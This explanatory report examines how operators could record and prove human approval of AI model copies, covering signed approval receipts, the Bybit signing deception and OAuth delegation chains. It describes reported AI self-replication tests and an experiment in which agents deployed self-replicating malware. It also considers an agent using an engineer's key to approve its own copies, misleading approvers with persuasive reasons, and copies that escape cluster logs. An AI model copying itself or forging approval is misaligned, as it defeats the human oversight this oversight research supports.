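# Recording and proving human authorization of AI copies

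## What must be proved when a rule requires human approval for AI copies?

An AI model that is not running is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that can run it. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it and run the same model on a second machine. In this report, a copy is a separately running instance of the model, and a stored copy is a duplicate of the weights that is only on a disk. AI companies start and stop copies throughout the day because each copy can serve only a limited number of users. Some researchers and governments worry that a model could obtain its own weights and start more copies on machines where nobody asked for them and perhaps nobody can switch them off.

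Several proposed rules would forbid an AI system from copying itself unless a human has approved it. An enforcer checking whether an operator followed such a rule has to work from records, because the approval and the copying have already happened and the copy has often stopped running.

### The wording of the proposed rules

The best-known wording of this rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval ...". A red line is something an AI system must never do or never be able to do. This one is meant to cover both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories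 included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union used similar words, but only to describe a danger. They did not undertake to prohibit anything. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" as one way a system might evade human oversight and so pose a severe risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the outcome as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

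Small differences between the two phrases change what must be proved. The IDAIS signatories wrote "should be able to", so on a literal reading a system breaches the red line by having the ability, even if it never uses it. An inspector would check for that ability by testing the system, and approval records would be of little use. Records matter for the narrower question of whether a particular act of copying was approved. The signatories also asked for approval *and* assistance, so a human must have helped as well as agreed, and a signature on a form would not be enough. The ministers wrote approval *or* permission, which a standing permission given months earlier might satisfy.

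"Explicit" presumably rules out approval by silence. It is less clear whether an engineer who sets software to start more copies whenever traffic rises has explicitly approved each one, including a copy that starts while she is asleep. The word "human" is too broad on its own, because it would let a thief who steals the weights approve the copies he runs at home. A workable rule would have to require approval from a named person with the authority to give it, referred to here as the approver.

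Neither the scientists nor the ministers explained how to show that a human had approved a copy, though the scientists came closer. They wanted governments to register powerful models and large training runs, and developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later made this a duty to satisfy domestic authorities. But a register of models and training runs does not list running copies. The forms of demonstration that the Beijing signatories suggested (evaluations, quantitative guarantees, mathematical proofs) concern what a system can do, and none would show whether a person approved a particular copy. The gap is understandable in a short declaration of principle, but a regulator applying the rule would face it immediately.

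AI systems are getting closer to being able to copy themselves without human approval. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many of the component tasks. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that the best model in its replication tests succeeded 81 percent of the time, up from about 6 percent a year earlier (The Decoder, *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*). In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) wrote that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. They added that small models would match them by the end of 2026 if they kept improving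 at their historical rate.

The testing was simplified in that the testers had removed some security steps, as The Straits Times noted in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the Anthropic post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He may well be right that the post exaggerates the urgency. The problem of proof exists either way, because an investigator looking for an unapproved copy has to find it among all the copies that ordinary software starts for routine reasons.

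### How copies arise in ordinary operation

A busy AI service runs many copies of the same model at once. A program called a load balancer distributes users' requests among the copies, and another program starts more copies when the existing ones can't keep up and stops some when traffic falls. A person chose the settings, typically a minimum and maximum number of copies, but nobody decides whether to start each individual copy.

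Copies also fail, for example when a machine overheats or a program runs out of memory. When a copy stops responding, the control software starts a replacement, which usually leaves the number of running copies unchanged. But if the machine has only lost its network connection, the original may still be running, and two copies may run for some minutes while the operator believes there is one.

Sub-agents cause a different sort of confusion. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a command line or a browser. Faced with a long task, it may hand parts of it to sub-agents, which are fresh sessions of the same model with instructions of their own. To somebody reading the agent's transcript this looks like a model multiplying itself. On the servers often nothing new has started, because the weights are already in memory and one running copy can deal with many sessions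 at once. (The opposite error is possible as well. A large model may not fit on one chip, so operators spread a single copy over eight or more, and a monitoring tool that counts processes can report eight copies where there is one.)

Operators also keep copies of the weights that do not run. Some are backups, and others are stored near the machines that will need them so that a restart takes minutes instead of hours. These stored copies do nothing by themselves, but every later copy is made from one.

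Finally, developers fine-tune models, meaning they train a finished model a little further on extra material, for instance to make it better at legal questions. This produces a new weights file with slightly different numbers. Whether the result is a copy of the old model or a new model depends on how "copy" is defined, and the IDAIS signatories avoided the question by covering both.

| Event | New start? | More copies running at once? | Same weights file? |
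|---|---|---|---|
| More copies for rising traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart after a failure | Yes | Normally no | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Usually no | Usually no | Yes |
| Stored backup | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version goes into service | Yes | Yes, unless it replaces an older copy | No |

Scheduling software started most of these copies, and engineers made the backups. None of these cases necessarily involves an AI system copying itself. But an unapproved self-copy, if it leaves any trace on a server, may leave the same kind of entry as a routine restart. So an operator who wants to show that no system copied itself without approval has to account for the routine starts too.

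### What counts as a copy

An inspector who counted copies by the second column of that table would get a different number from one who counted by the third, so a rule about copies needs clear definitions. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reports that participants in discussion groups in Athens examined definitional clarity as one of the requirements for an enforceable red line.

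The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a practical definition of self-copying in RepliBench, the test suite that Black and Stickland's team built. An agent deploys a copy of itself when it serves a set of model weights and runs an agent script on another machine. The testers then check whether the copy can do the same task. The agent script is the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. Either the weights or the script can be copied without the other.

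SecurityWeek described an experiment in *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* in which Anthropic's researchers started three instances of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The three agents may have shared one set of weights in memory rather than each having its own copy, because models of this size normally run on the company's large servers and not on the agent's own machine.

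*Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source framework that sends queries to a language model elsewhere. Such an agent can spread by copying only its text files, without copying any model weights, so a rule that counted copies of weights would not cover it. Counting copies of agents instead would cover it, but would also include many harmless sub-agents.

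Palisade's headline figure raises a related doubt about what counts as self-copying. According to The Decoder, the models that the testers reached through an API (a connection to the developer's own servers) copied and launched the weights of Qwen, a different model. On a strict reading, they did not copy themselves. Under the wider IDAIS wording, the copying counts only if Qwen has "similar or greater abilities", and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

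For keeping records, the narrow definition of a copy is the most useful. It defines a copy as a separately running instance of a model, with its own set of weights in memory, which an operator can start and stop without affecting the others. This definition suits record-keeping because a machine can log each start and stop, and an outsider can check the weights file. It excludes agents of the OpenClaw type, so legislators who wanted to cover those would have to add a second rule for agent files. A rule also has to state how it treats stored copies and fine-tuned versions, which the definition leaves open.

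### The five facts

Suppose that an operator claims "a human approved every copy". To check the claim, an investigator has to establish five things.

1. Which copy existed: which weights it ran, on which machine, from when to when.
2. Which person approved it. An account name is not yet a person, and an agent that works with an engineer's password will appear in many records as the engineer.
3. What the approval covered, such as the model, the number of copies, the place and the period.
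4. That the approval came before the copy started. An approver who signs afterwards has forgiven the copy, which is different from having authorized it.
5. That there were no other copies.

An operator can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. For example, the correct manager may have approved a different version of the model, or approved the correct version a day late.

The fifth fact is harder to prove than the other four. The operator can prove those by producing documents about a particular copy, but the fifth also concerns copies that may have no documents. Perfect paperwork for forty approved copies would not prove it, because one more copy could have run without approval. It therefore helps to allow three verdicts on a claim like "every copy was approved": supported by the records, contradicted by them because they show a copy that no approval covers, or undecidable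 because the records could look the same whether or not another copy ran. Operators will be tempted to present an undecidable claim as a supported one.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and logs

Four basic tools turn up in nearly every scheme for recording approval, and none of them is specific to AI.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one of the nine billion numbers in a small model's weights changes about half of the bits, in no visible pattern. There are 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody has published a way to find two different files with the same hash. An approver can therefore identify a model beyond reasonable dispute by writing down its hash.

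A hash identifies only a file. Engineers often round the numbers in a model to make it smaller and faster, and the rounded model has a different hash even though it behaves almost like the original. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and put all the changes into a small extra file, so the main file keeps its hash while the model behaves differently. A careful record would therefore list the hash of every file that the copy loads.

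A key pair is two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Existing computers can't work out the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time.

The owner of a key pair can use it to sign a document digitally. The owner's software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, a short string that travels with the document. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the document. The check succeeds only if that private key signed exactly that document. If someone later changes "40 copies" to "43 copies", the document's hash changes and the check fails. A successful check therefore identifies the key that was used. Linking the key to a person and the signature to a time of day takes further evidence, which bears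 on the second and fourth facts.

A log is a list of events in time order, which software normally writes without human help. A deployment log records when copies start, move and stop. One entry might contain the date, the time 09:02:11, the name of a machine, the word "start" and the hash of the weights. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. A log with integrity can still be incomplete, for example if an engineer or an agent manually started a copy on a machine that does not send events to the log.

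### An example: 40 copies approved, 43 starts found

An approver at an AI company signs a record that allows up to 40 copies of one model build in one cluster, from 09:00 on 6 May to 09:00 on 9 May. A build is a specific version of a model, and she identifies it by its hash. A cluster is a group of machines that one control program manages. Some weeks later, an investigator reads the cluster's deployment log and finds 43 starts.

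The 43 starts may not mean that three copies were unapproved, because "up to 40 copies" could limit either the number running at once or the total number started. Suppose three copies crashed during the 72 hours and the control software replaced them, so that no more than 40 ever ran at once. If the approver meant 40 at once, the operator stayed within the limit. If she meant 40 in total, the last three starts exceeded it. The first reading is probably more natural, since people who plan computing capacity think about how much runs at once, but a written definition would save an investigator from guessing. If one of the three machines recorded as crashed had only lost its connection, then 41 copies ran for a while, and the operator broke the limit on either reading without anyone having decided to.

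Other explanations concern other facts on the list. One copy may be recorded as starting at 08:58 on 6 May, two minutes before the approval began, though that machine's clock may have been slow. Another may have a hash that does not match the approved model's because an engineer put a fine-tuned version into service and thought of it as the same model. A copy that started properly at 08:50 on 9 May may still have been running at noon, after the approval ended. That was allowed only if the approver required copies to start within the approved period, but not to stop by the end of it.

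Even if the investigator resolves all of this and matches each of the 43 starts to the approval, the fifth fact remains unproved, because the log covers only one cluster. If somebody, or the model itself, had copied the weights to a rented server in another country, or to one of the cheap television boxes that Zhou and Freeman discuss, starting that copy would not have added a line to the log, and the investigator would still have counted 43 starts.

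## What does a signed approval record contain, and what does the signature prove?

If the approver in the example approved the 40 copies by clicking a button in her company's software, the software would add a line to a database that the company's engineers could usually edit. An investigator who read that line weeks later would have to take the company's word that she clicked the button and that her screen showed 40. If she instead signed a record with a private key, the investigator could check the record without trusting the database.

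The EMILIA Protocol authorization receipt is one of the more detailed designs for a signed approval record. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes how a named person can sign one exact action before an AI agent carries it out. The document is an Internet-Draft, a type of working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A single company, EMILIA Protocol, Inc., proposed it, and the IETF has not adopted it. Each version expires after six months at most. The July 2026 version was number 06, and by mid-August Schrock had reached number 12 and withdrawn some of the July claims.

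The draft is useful despite its status because it covers a step that similar proposals skip. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) points out that several formats for recording what agents do reserve a place for human authorization without defining what belongs there. That observation serves the interests of a company with a product that fills this gap, but the draft also includes a long and fairly frank list of the design's weaknesses.

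### From the request to the receipt

In Schrock's main example, an AI agent proposes a $2.4 million bank transfer and a company's financial controller approves it. The same steps would work for starting copies of a model.

The process begins with an action object, a short structured text that describes the proposed action. It lists the type of action, the system that will carry it out, details such as the amount and recipient, the requester, the applicable policy and the time of the request. Software then puts the text into a fixed format and computes its SHA-256 hash. The format has to be fixed because a different order of fields or a stray space would change the hash.

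Next, the approval service (software that collects approvals and may belong to the AI company or an outside vendor) prepares a second text for the approver to sign. This text contains the hash of the action object and the conditions of the approval. One condition is the policy, a numbered set of rules about who must approve what. In the example, the policy requires two approvers for transfers above $100,000. The text includes a hash of the policy version in force, so the company can't later relax the rule and claim that one signature was always enough.

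The text also contains an expiry time (15 minutes after issue in the example) and a nonce, a long random number that the service uses only once. The nonce distinguishes each approval from every other, even if the same person approves an identical action twice.

The approver then signs on her own device. The draft relies on WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, which let people log in to websites with a fingerprint or PIN. In an ordinary login, the website sends the device a random number to sign. Here, the approval service sends the hash of the approval text, and the device signs it only after checking her fingerprint or PIN. If she refuses, she signs the refusal, and nobody can use that request again.

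When a system performs the approved action, it marks the approval as used and must reject any later attempt to use it. Without this step, somebody could present the approval for 40 copies twice and start 80. In July Schrock claimed that an approval would work only once "globally". The August version limits the claim to systems that share one list of used approvals, which is surely right, since two clusters with separate lists could each accept the same approval. Schrock also added a field naming the system that should accept the approval, so a correctly built second cluster would reject it.

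Finally, the service assembles a receipt from the action object, the signed texts, the note that the approval has been used, and a short proof that a log contains the receipt. With the public keys of the log and of the directory that lists approvers, an investigator can check the receipt offline, even if the company has closed. Her software recomputes the hashes, checks each signature, confirms that there were enough approvers and that the requester was not one of them, checks the proof from the log, and compares the times. She cannot learn offline whether the company later cancelled an approver's key.

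A valid receipt does not prove that the action depended on the approval. In the strongest arrangement that Schrock describes, the system that carries out the action checks for the approval first and does not act without it. For AI copies, that system would be the cluster's control software. In the weakest arrangement, actions go ahead regardless and the receipts exist only for auditors. A company using the weakest arrangement could have a valid receipt for the 40 copies and still run any number of others without one.

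The draft requires each receipt to state which arrangement was in force, but the company's reference software does not yet do this. Schrock admits that the software also does not yet downgrade receipts when the approval service alone controls the directory of approvers, or check approvers who act on authority delegated by someone else. All three gaps were still open in August.

Outside testing has been limited. The company's three checking programs are in one repository, so their agreement is weak evidence that the specification is clear. According to Schrock, a separate author's checking program passed 164 test cases on 11 July 2026, but the set of tests has grown since. The company has also used computers to check mathematical models of the process. These checks show, for instance, that no requester can approve its own request if the system follows the rules. They do not cover the directory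 and cannot show that a real deployment follows the rules.

### A record for the 40 copies

Because Schrock wrote mainly about actions like payments, the draft has no ready-made fields for AI copies. A careful version of the approver's record, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 hash of every file the copies load, beginning with 7c1e…b94a | Any model could run under the approval |
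| Maximum number | 40 running at once; replacements for failed copies allowed | 43 starts and 4,300 starts both fit the approval |
| Place | Cluster East-2 | A copy on a rented server abroad could pass as approved |
| Period | Copies may run from 09:00 UTC on 6 May 2026 to 09:00 UTC on 9 May 2026 | No copy can be too early or too late |
| Purpose | Answering customers' questions | The company can put the copies to any other work |
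| Requester | Capacity-planning software | Nobody can check that requester and approver differ |
| Approver | Name, role and key number of the head of deployment | The investigator has to work back from the key to a person |
| Policy | Deployment policy, version 12, and its hash | The required number of approvers is open to argument |
| Use of the approval | One use, before 16:15 UTC on 5 May 2026; nonce | Somebody could use the approval again for 40 more copies |

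The deadline in the last row is easy to confuse with the period. Under the draft, the approved action has to take place before the approval expires, which may be only 15 minutes after the request, but the copies are to start the next morning and run for three days. One solution is for the approver to approve the issuing of a permission. A server then issues the permission at once, and it is valid from 6 to 9 May. The August version allows this, though Schrock adds that nobody may reuse the receipt itself as approval for each later operation.

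The entries for the number and the period answer two of the earlier questions about the 43 starts. The approval covered replacements for copies that had really stopped, but not the copy that was still running at noon on 9 May.

Omitting the hash of the weights would do the most damage. Suppose the record identified the model only as "the customer support model, current version", and an engineer put a fine-tuned version into service on 8 May. The company could say that the fine-tuned version had become the current one. The investigator might know from the deployment log which file each copy loaded, but she would have nothing in the approval to compare it with. She therefore couldn't determine whether the approver had approved the model used in any of the 43 starts, including the proper ones. The company could not fix this by adding the hash later, because the approver's signature would not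 cover it.

The other omissions are bad, but they leave the rest of the record usable. If the place is missing, for example, the investigator can still check the model, the number and the dates. The investigator may even be able to recover a missing name from the key.

A competing draft, *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), makes the model part of what the user signs. The user signs a "model state commitment", presumably a hash or something similar, together with limits on what the agent may do, a time window and a hash of the agent's instructions. A company that used the EMILIA format would have to add the same requirement to its own policy.

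### Who holds the private key

Anyone who can use the private key can produce the approver's signature, so the investigator needs to know where the key was kept. Schrock recommends keeping it inside a phone, a laptop's security chip or a small plug-in security key, and having the device sign only after a fingerprint or PIN check. Someone who steals the device still has to pass that check.

A key may also be stored in software on the approver's computer or phone. This is convenient on machines that cannot use a security key, but malicious software may be able to use the key without her involvement. This is a particular worry with AI agents, because an agent running on an engineer's laptop with her permissions might be able to read the key file and approve its own request in her name.

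In some older systems, the approval service keeps the key on its own server and signs for the approver after she logs in. Suppose the AI company runs that service. On 20 May, after the investigator's first letter arrives, an administrator has the server sign a record for 43 copies and date it 5 May. The signature would verify in the same way whether or not the approver had clicked "approve". It therefore proves only that the company's server signed the record, and a reader has to trust the company about whether she approved it and when. Schrock requires a label on such receipts for this reason and advises against building new systems this way.

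A signature that the operator could have produced alone still stops outsiders from altering the record and commits the operator to a statement it may later regret. But the operator should not expect that signature to count in its favor if it is accused of unapproved copying.

A label saying that the key was in a secure device also needs supporting evidence, because a program can imitate such a device. The draft advises companies to keep the device's attestation, a signed statement about its hardware, from the day they register the key. An investigator would do well to ask for it.

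### From keys to people

Checking a signature identifies the key that made it. To link that key to a person, the investigator uses a directory that lists each approver's identifier, public key, type of key storage, roles and validity dates. The receipt includes a proof that the approver's key was in this directory.

Whoever controls the directory can fake an approval without breaking any cryptography. An approval service that cannot forge the head of deployment's signature can still create its own key and list it under her name. Schrock calls this "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The draft therefore requires the company that uses the service to sign the directory with the company's own key. If the company lets the service run the directory, a company administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry.

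This protects an honest company against a dishonest vendor. It is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the company, because the company holds the directory key and employs everyone who could countersign. The company could list a new key under a former employee's name. Giving an outsider a dated copy of the directory before the AI copies start running would make that much harder.

The directory also depends on someone having checked the person's identity when the company registered the device. Schrock's draft does not cover that check, and EMILIA Protocol's *EP Architecture* (2026) describes the rules for tying a key to a named person as work in progress. For now, an investigator would probably ask the personnel department who was present at registration, what identification they saw, and whether anyone recorded it.

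A company can require two approvers, so that one careless or dishonest person cannot authorize an action alone. Each approver signs a separate text about the same action. In the August version, the two texts also share a random number unique to that round of approval. Suppose Anna approves a request on Monday but Ben refuses it, and on Tuesday Ben approves an identical request but Anna refuses. Without the shared number, someone might present Anna's Monday signature and Ben's Tuesday signature as a joint approval.

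The requester cannot be one of the approvers, so an agent that asked for more copies of itself could not approve them. But the rule compares identifiers, so if an engineer tells an agent to request more copies, the agent counts as the requester and the engineer could approve the request, unless the company's policy forbids it. A second signature also doesn't help if the two approvers collude, if someone coerces one of them, or if one person has registered under two names. Schrock acknowledges these three limits and claims only that the receipts would leave a signed trail to the people involved.

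### What a valid signature leaves open

If the key was on the approver's device and the directory is correct, the signature proves that a key registered under her name signed exactly these bytes, including the weights hash, the number 40, the cluster and the dates. This is strong evidence of the scope of the approval, the third fact the investigator has to establish, but weaker evidence of the second, the identity of the person who approved.

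The signature does not show who held the device, which reports only that someone passed its fingerprint or PIN check. A colleague who knows the PIN can pass the check too, and people share PINs for ordinary reasons, such as keeping work going while the approver is on a plane. The signature also does not reliably show when the approver signed, because the signing side supplies the time in the record, and a thief with the key could enter an earlier date. Independent evidence of the time has to come from another source, such as a log outside the company's control.

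The signature also does not show what she understood. She may have approved 40 copies without knowing that they could start further copies, or what the model could do. Whether that matters depends on the rule. A rule requiring "explicit human approval" seems to require that she knew what she was approving, but no signature scheme can verify that, and a court might well treat a signature as binding on someone who had not read the document.

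Finally, the signature does not prove what the approver saw on her screen. Most security keys have no display, so she reads a description of the action on her computer and touches the key, which signs a hash she never sees. If the computer shows her one action and sends the key the hash of another, she produces a genuine signature for something she did not intend. Schrock calls this "the gravest risk in this protocol".

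The basic receipt proves which action the approver signed, but it cannot reveal that her screen showed a different one, because it contains no picture of the screen. In the July version, Schrock still claimed that any difference between what the approver saw and what the system later did could be detected afterwards, because the receipt contains the full action she signed. Schrock corrected the claim in August, crediting Arun Thallapelly, who had written a competing proposal.

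### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves whom the FBI (2025) linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The money was in a wallet that Bybit managed through Safe{Wallet}, a service that lets several people control a wallet jointly. Every transaction needed three signatures. The one that led to the theft had valid signatures from three of the six authorized signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025).

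Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said in a livestream that night that he was the last of the three signers (CertiK, *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*). He thought he was approving a routine transfer between the company's accounts. Half an hour later, his chief financial officer called to tell him about the theft (The Star, *A US$1.5bil hack*, 2025).

Bybit (2025) said that the attackers used a Safe developer's stolen credentials to deceive the signers into approving a malicious transaction, and that its own systems showed no sign of a break-in. Bybit had an obvious interest in blaming Safe, its supplier, but Safe's own team also traced the attack to one of its developers' machines and to "a disguised malicious transaction" (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Safe had no reason to admit this if it was untrue.

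Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the deception for the security firm NCC Group. The attackers had altered a script on Safe's web page so that, when a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction, it sent a different one to be signed. The script then restored the original details, so that the next signer would also see the expected transfer on the page. The substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one that the attackers had written, which they then used to empty the wallet.

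The signers probably had the true data in front of them for a moment. A hardware wallet, the small device that holds a signer's private key, may display what it is about to sign. But almost nobody could have read it. In Rivas and colleagues' comparison, the genuine and malicious requests were both mostly long strings of characters, and one of the most important differences was a 1 in place of a 0. American Banker reported that Zhou later complained that such a device "shows a lot of code" and began to say that he had not checked it fully.

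Checking the signatures would have confirmed that three authorized keys had signed that transaction and that nobody had altered it since. Bybit's investigators needed other evidence to prove the deception. They examined files that the browsers had saved on the three signers' computers, and archived versions of the web page, which suggested that the attackers had added their code two days before the theft (Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*). The signers' story would have been harder to support if they had cleared those files from their browsers.

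Three signatures gave little more protection than one, because all three signers relied on the same web page. Two approvers at an AI company who used the same approval service would have the same problem. Their screens could show 40 copies of the customer support model while the text they signed contained the hash of a different model. The weights hash is the most important field for the investigator, but the approvers would be unlikely to notice the mismatch because the hash is 64 random-looking characters, which makes it the hardest field to check by eye.

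### Making sure that approvers see and read what they sign

The simplest precaution in the draft requires the signing software to build its description from the exact text it hashes, not from a separate summary. For important actions, the company must also set the description's layout in its policy, whose hash the approver signs. These rules prevent honest mistakes, but they would not have stopped the Bybit thieves, who controlled the software that was supposed to follow the rules.

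A second screen is a better defence. For the most sensitive actions, Schrock requires the main details to appear on a display that the approval service does not control. The cluster's control software could send the message "40 copies, customer support model 3.2, cluster East-2, until 9 May" to the approver's phone, and she would compare it with the details on her laptop before signing. An attacker would have to compromise both systems. The phone would have to take the model's name from an independent list of approved hashes, and the company would have to protect that list too.

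The August version also offers a way to record the text that the software prepared for display. The approver's signature can cover a hash of that text, so an investigator can later check whether the text matched the action and rule out some innocent and malicious explanations for a disputed approval. As Schrock concedes, the investigator still cannot prove that the text reached the physical screen or that anyone understood it.

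An AI agent might also use persuasion to mislead the approver. The draft allows an agent to attach a reason of up to 280 characters to its request, such as "exceeds my limit; deadline tonight". Schrock requires the signing software to show the reason as plain text, labeled as the agent's unverified claim. The company's policy software must not require fewer approvers because the reason sounds good. These rules are sensible, but a well-written reason may still convince a tired approver.

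Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, so that the check doesn't depend on anyone's attention. They think it might have prevented the Bybit theft. An AI company could similarly have its cluster reject any request with a weights hash that is not on the list of released models, or for more than, say, 60 copies, regardless of how the request is signed. Of all these measures, this one probably gives the most protection for the effort when authorizing AI copies, because a program, unlike a person, can compare two hashes perfectly every time.

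Companies can also test whether their approvers read what they sign. With the approvers' advance agreement, the company runs drills in which the screen shows something that does not match the request, and counts how often each approver notices. If an approver misses eight mismatches out of ten, an investigator has good reason to doubt that she checked the number on 5 May. A good result would make it more likely that she checked it, but would not prove that she did.

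The time that people take to sign is weaker evidence, but collecting it takes almost no effort. In Schrock's sample receipt, the approver signed three minutes and 35 seconds after the service issued the request. That is long enough to read a short description, but the approver may have spent most of it doing something else. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read nine fields in two seconds. Schrock also suggests tracking how often approvers refuse, because people who never refuse anything may be approving out of habit.

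All of these measures work less well as the number of requests grows. Schrock expects approvers who face too many requests to approve them without proper review, and advises companies to ask for signatures only on rare, high-risk actions. If a company required a separate signature for every copy, it would soon have many valid signatures from people who had stopped reading the requests. Approvers are more likely to pay attention to a single request covering a batch of 40 copies, but the control software then has to pass that approval on to every copy it starts.

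## How do authorization tokens carry one person's approval to many copies?

At 09:00 on 6 May, the cluster's control software starts launching the copies that the head of deployment approved the day before. Each machine that receives an order to load the weights has to check quickly that the order is authorized. Companies normally have the software present an authorization token, a short signed piece of data that the machine can check without fetching the signed approval record and working through the hashes.

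A token grants access now, while an approval record lets a company show later who agreed to that access. A token should expire quickly so that a thief gains little by copying it, but the record should stay checkable for years and be safe for anyone to read. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a payment design from the identity company ChainIT, keeps the two separate for this reason. Its payment credential works once and lasts for seconds or minutes. The permanent evidence contains the credential's identifier or hash, what it authorized, and whether it was used, cancelled or expired, but never the credential itself.

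The same piece of data can both grant access and prove approval if it states the limits the approver set and contains either her signature or the hash of the record she signed. Someone must also keep it, and it must stop granting access before it is archived. Ordinary access tokens usually don't meet these conditions, because a server signs them and software discards them when they expire.

Designers disagree about whether one token should both control access and serve as evidence. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) requires an agent to check the user's signed receipt before every action, and a log keeps the receipt's hash as evidence. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) described a similar check in March, with agents checking a token before they acted. The version of 6 October, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), instead states that the token "confers no authority"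 and forbids services to grant or refuse anything because of it. It argues that adding a second access check to a system gives attackers another target, and that the existing system can treat its refusals as malfunctions.

That is a fair point about software design, but a record can't prevent an unapproved start if no machine checks it first. A company that adopted the October version would therefore still need a separate token to control its cluster.

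### The ordinary OAuth flow

Most online services that let a program act for a person use OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving access without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an app that requests access to a user's calendar. The app sends the user to the calendar company's authorization server, where she logs in and sees what the app would be allowed to do. If she agrees, the server records a grant and gives the app a one-time code, which the app exchanges for an access token. The app attaches this token to each request, and the calendar service checks it before returning any appointments. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds a signed statement of who logged in.

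The head of deployment could authorize a capacity-planning agent in the same way. The AI company's authorization server would record a grant to start copies of the customer support model on East-2, and the agent would present its token to the control software.

The control software could then verify that a program with this token has this permission. It might not have any information about whether the program is an AI agent or what the agent can do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and sends it every record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat.

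South and colleagues propose a delegation credential, which extends OAuth and OpenID Connect by tying together the user, the agent and the permissions. A service could use it to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person allowed. The link to the person is only as reliable as the identity used to establish it. The proposal would allow anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity, but an investigator of AI copies should want something better than an email account.

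Many companies do not yet use even ordinary OAuth for their agents. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, and only 21.9 percent give agents their own identities. If ten agents share a key, an investigator cannot tell from the key which agent requested a particular copy or who approved it.

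A "yes" clicked in an agent's own chat window is also weaker evidence of authorization than it looks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which gives an agent part of the user's authority, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. The click may well be an approval in that sense, but the control software has only the agent's report of it unless the authorization server receives the click directly from the user and turns it into a permission.

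### A person authorizes A, A starts B, and B starts C

Suppose the head of deployment authorizes agent A to manage capacity for three days. A starts agent B to handle nighttime traffic, and B starts agent C, which requests more copies from the cluster. The first step is sound because the server has a grant that names both the approver and A.

When B needs access, A could pass B its own token, but B's requests would then look like A's. A could instead give B a shared company key, but then B's requests wouldn't identify the approver either. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020, works better. The authorization server receives A's token and issues B a new one, with a field that names the party acting on someone else's behalf. These fields can be nested, so C's token could record that C acts for B, which acts for A, which acts for the approver.

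Even then, the server must be reachable for every exchange, and the cluster has to accept the latest server's record of the earlier steps without proof. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a longer chain.

The approver's meaning can get lost as instructions are passed along, even if her name stays attached to them. Dalugoda compares this to an intern who is sent out for a coffee and comes back with a pound of beans. For example, the approver might ask A to keep response times down during a product launch. A then tells B to add capacity, and B tells C to start copies until the queue is empty. Each instruction may fall within the permission, and no access check would detect where the request changed.

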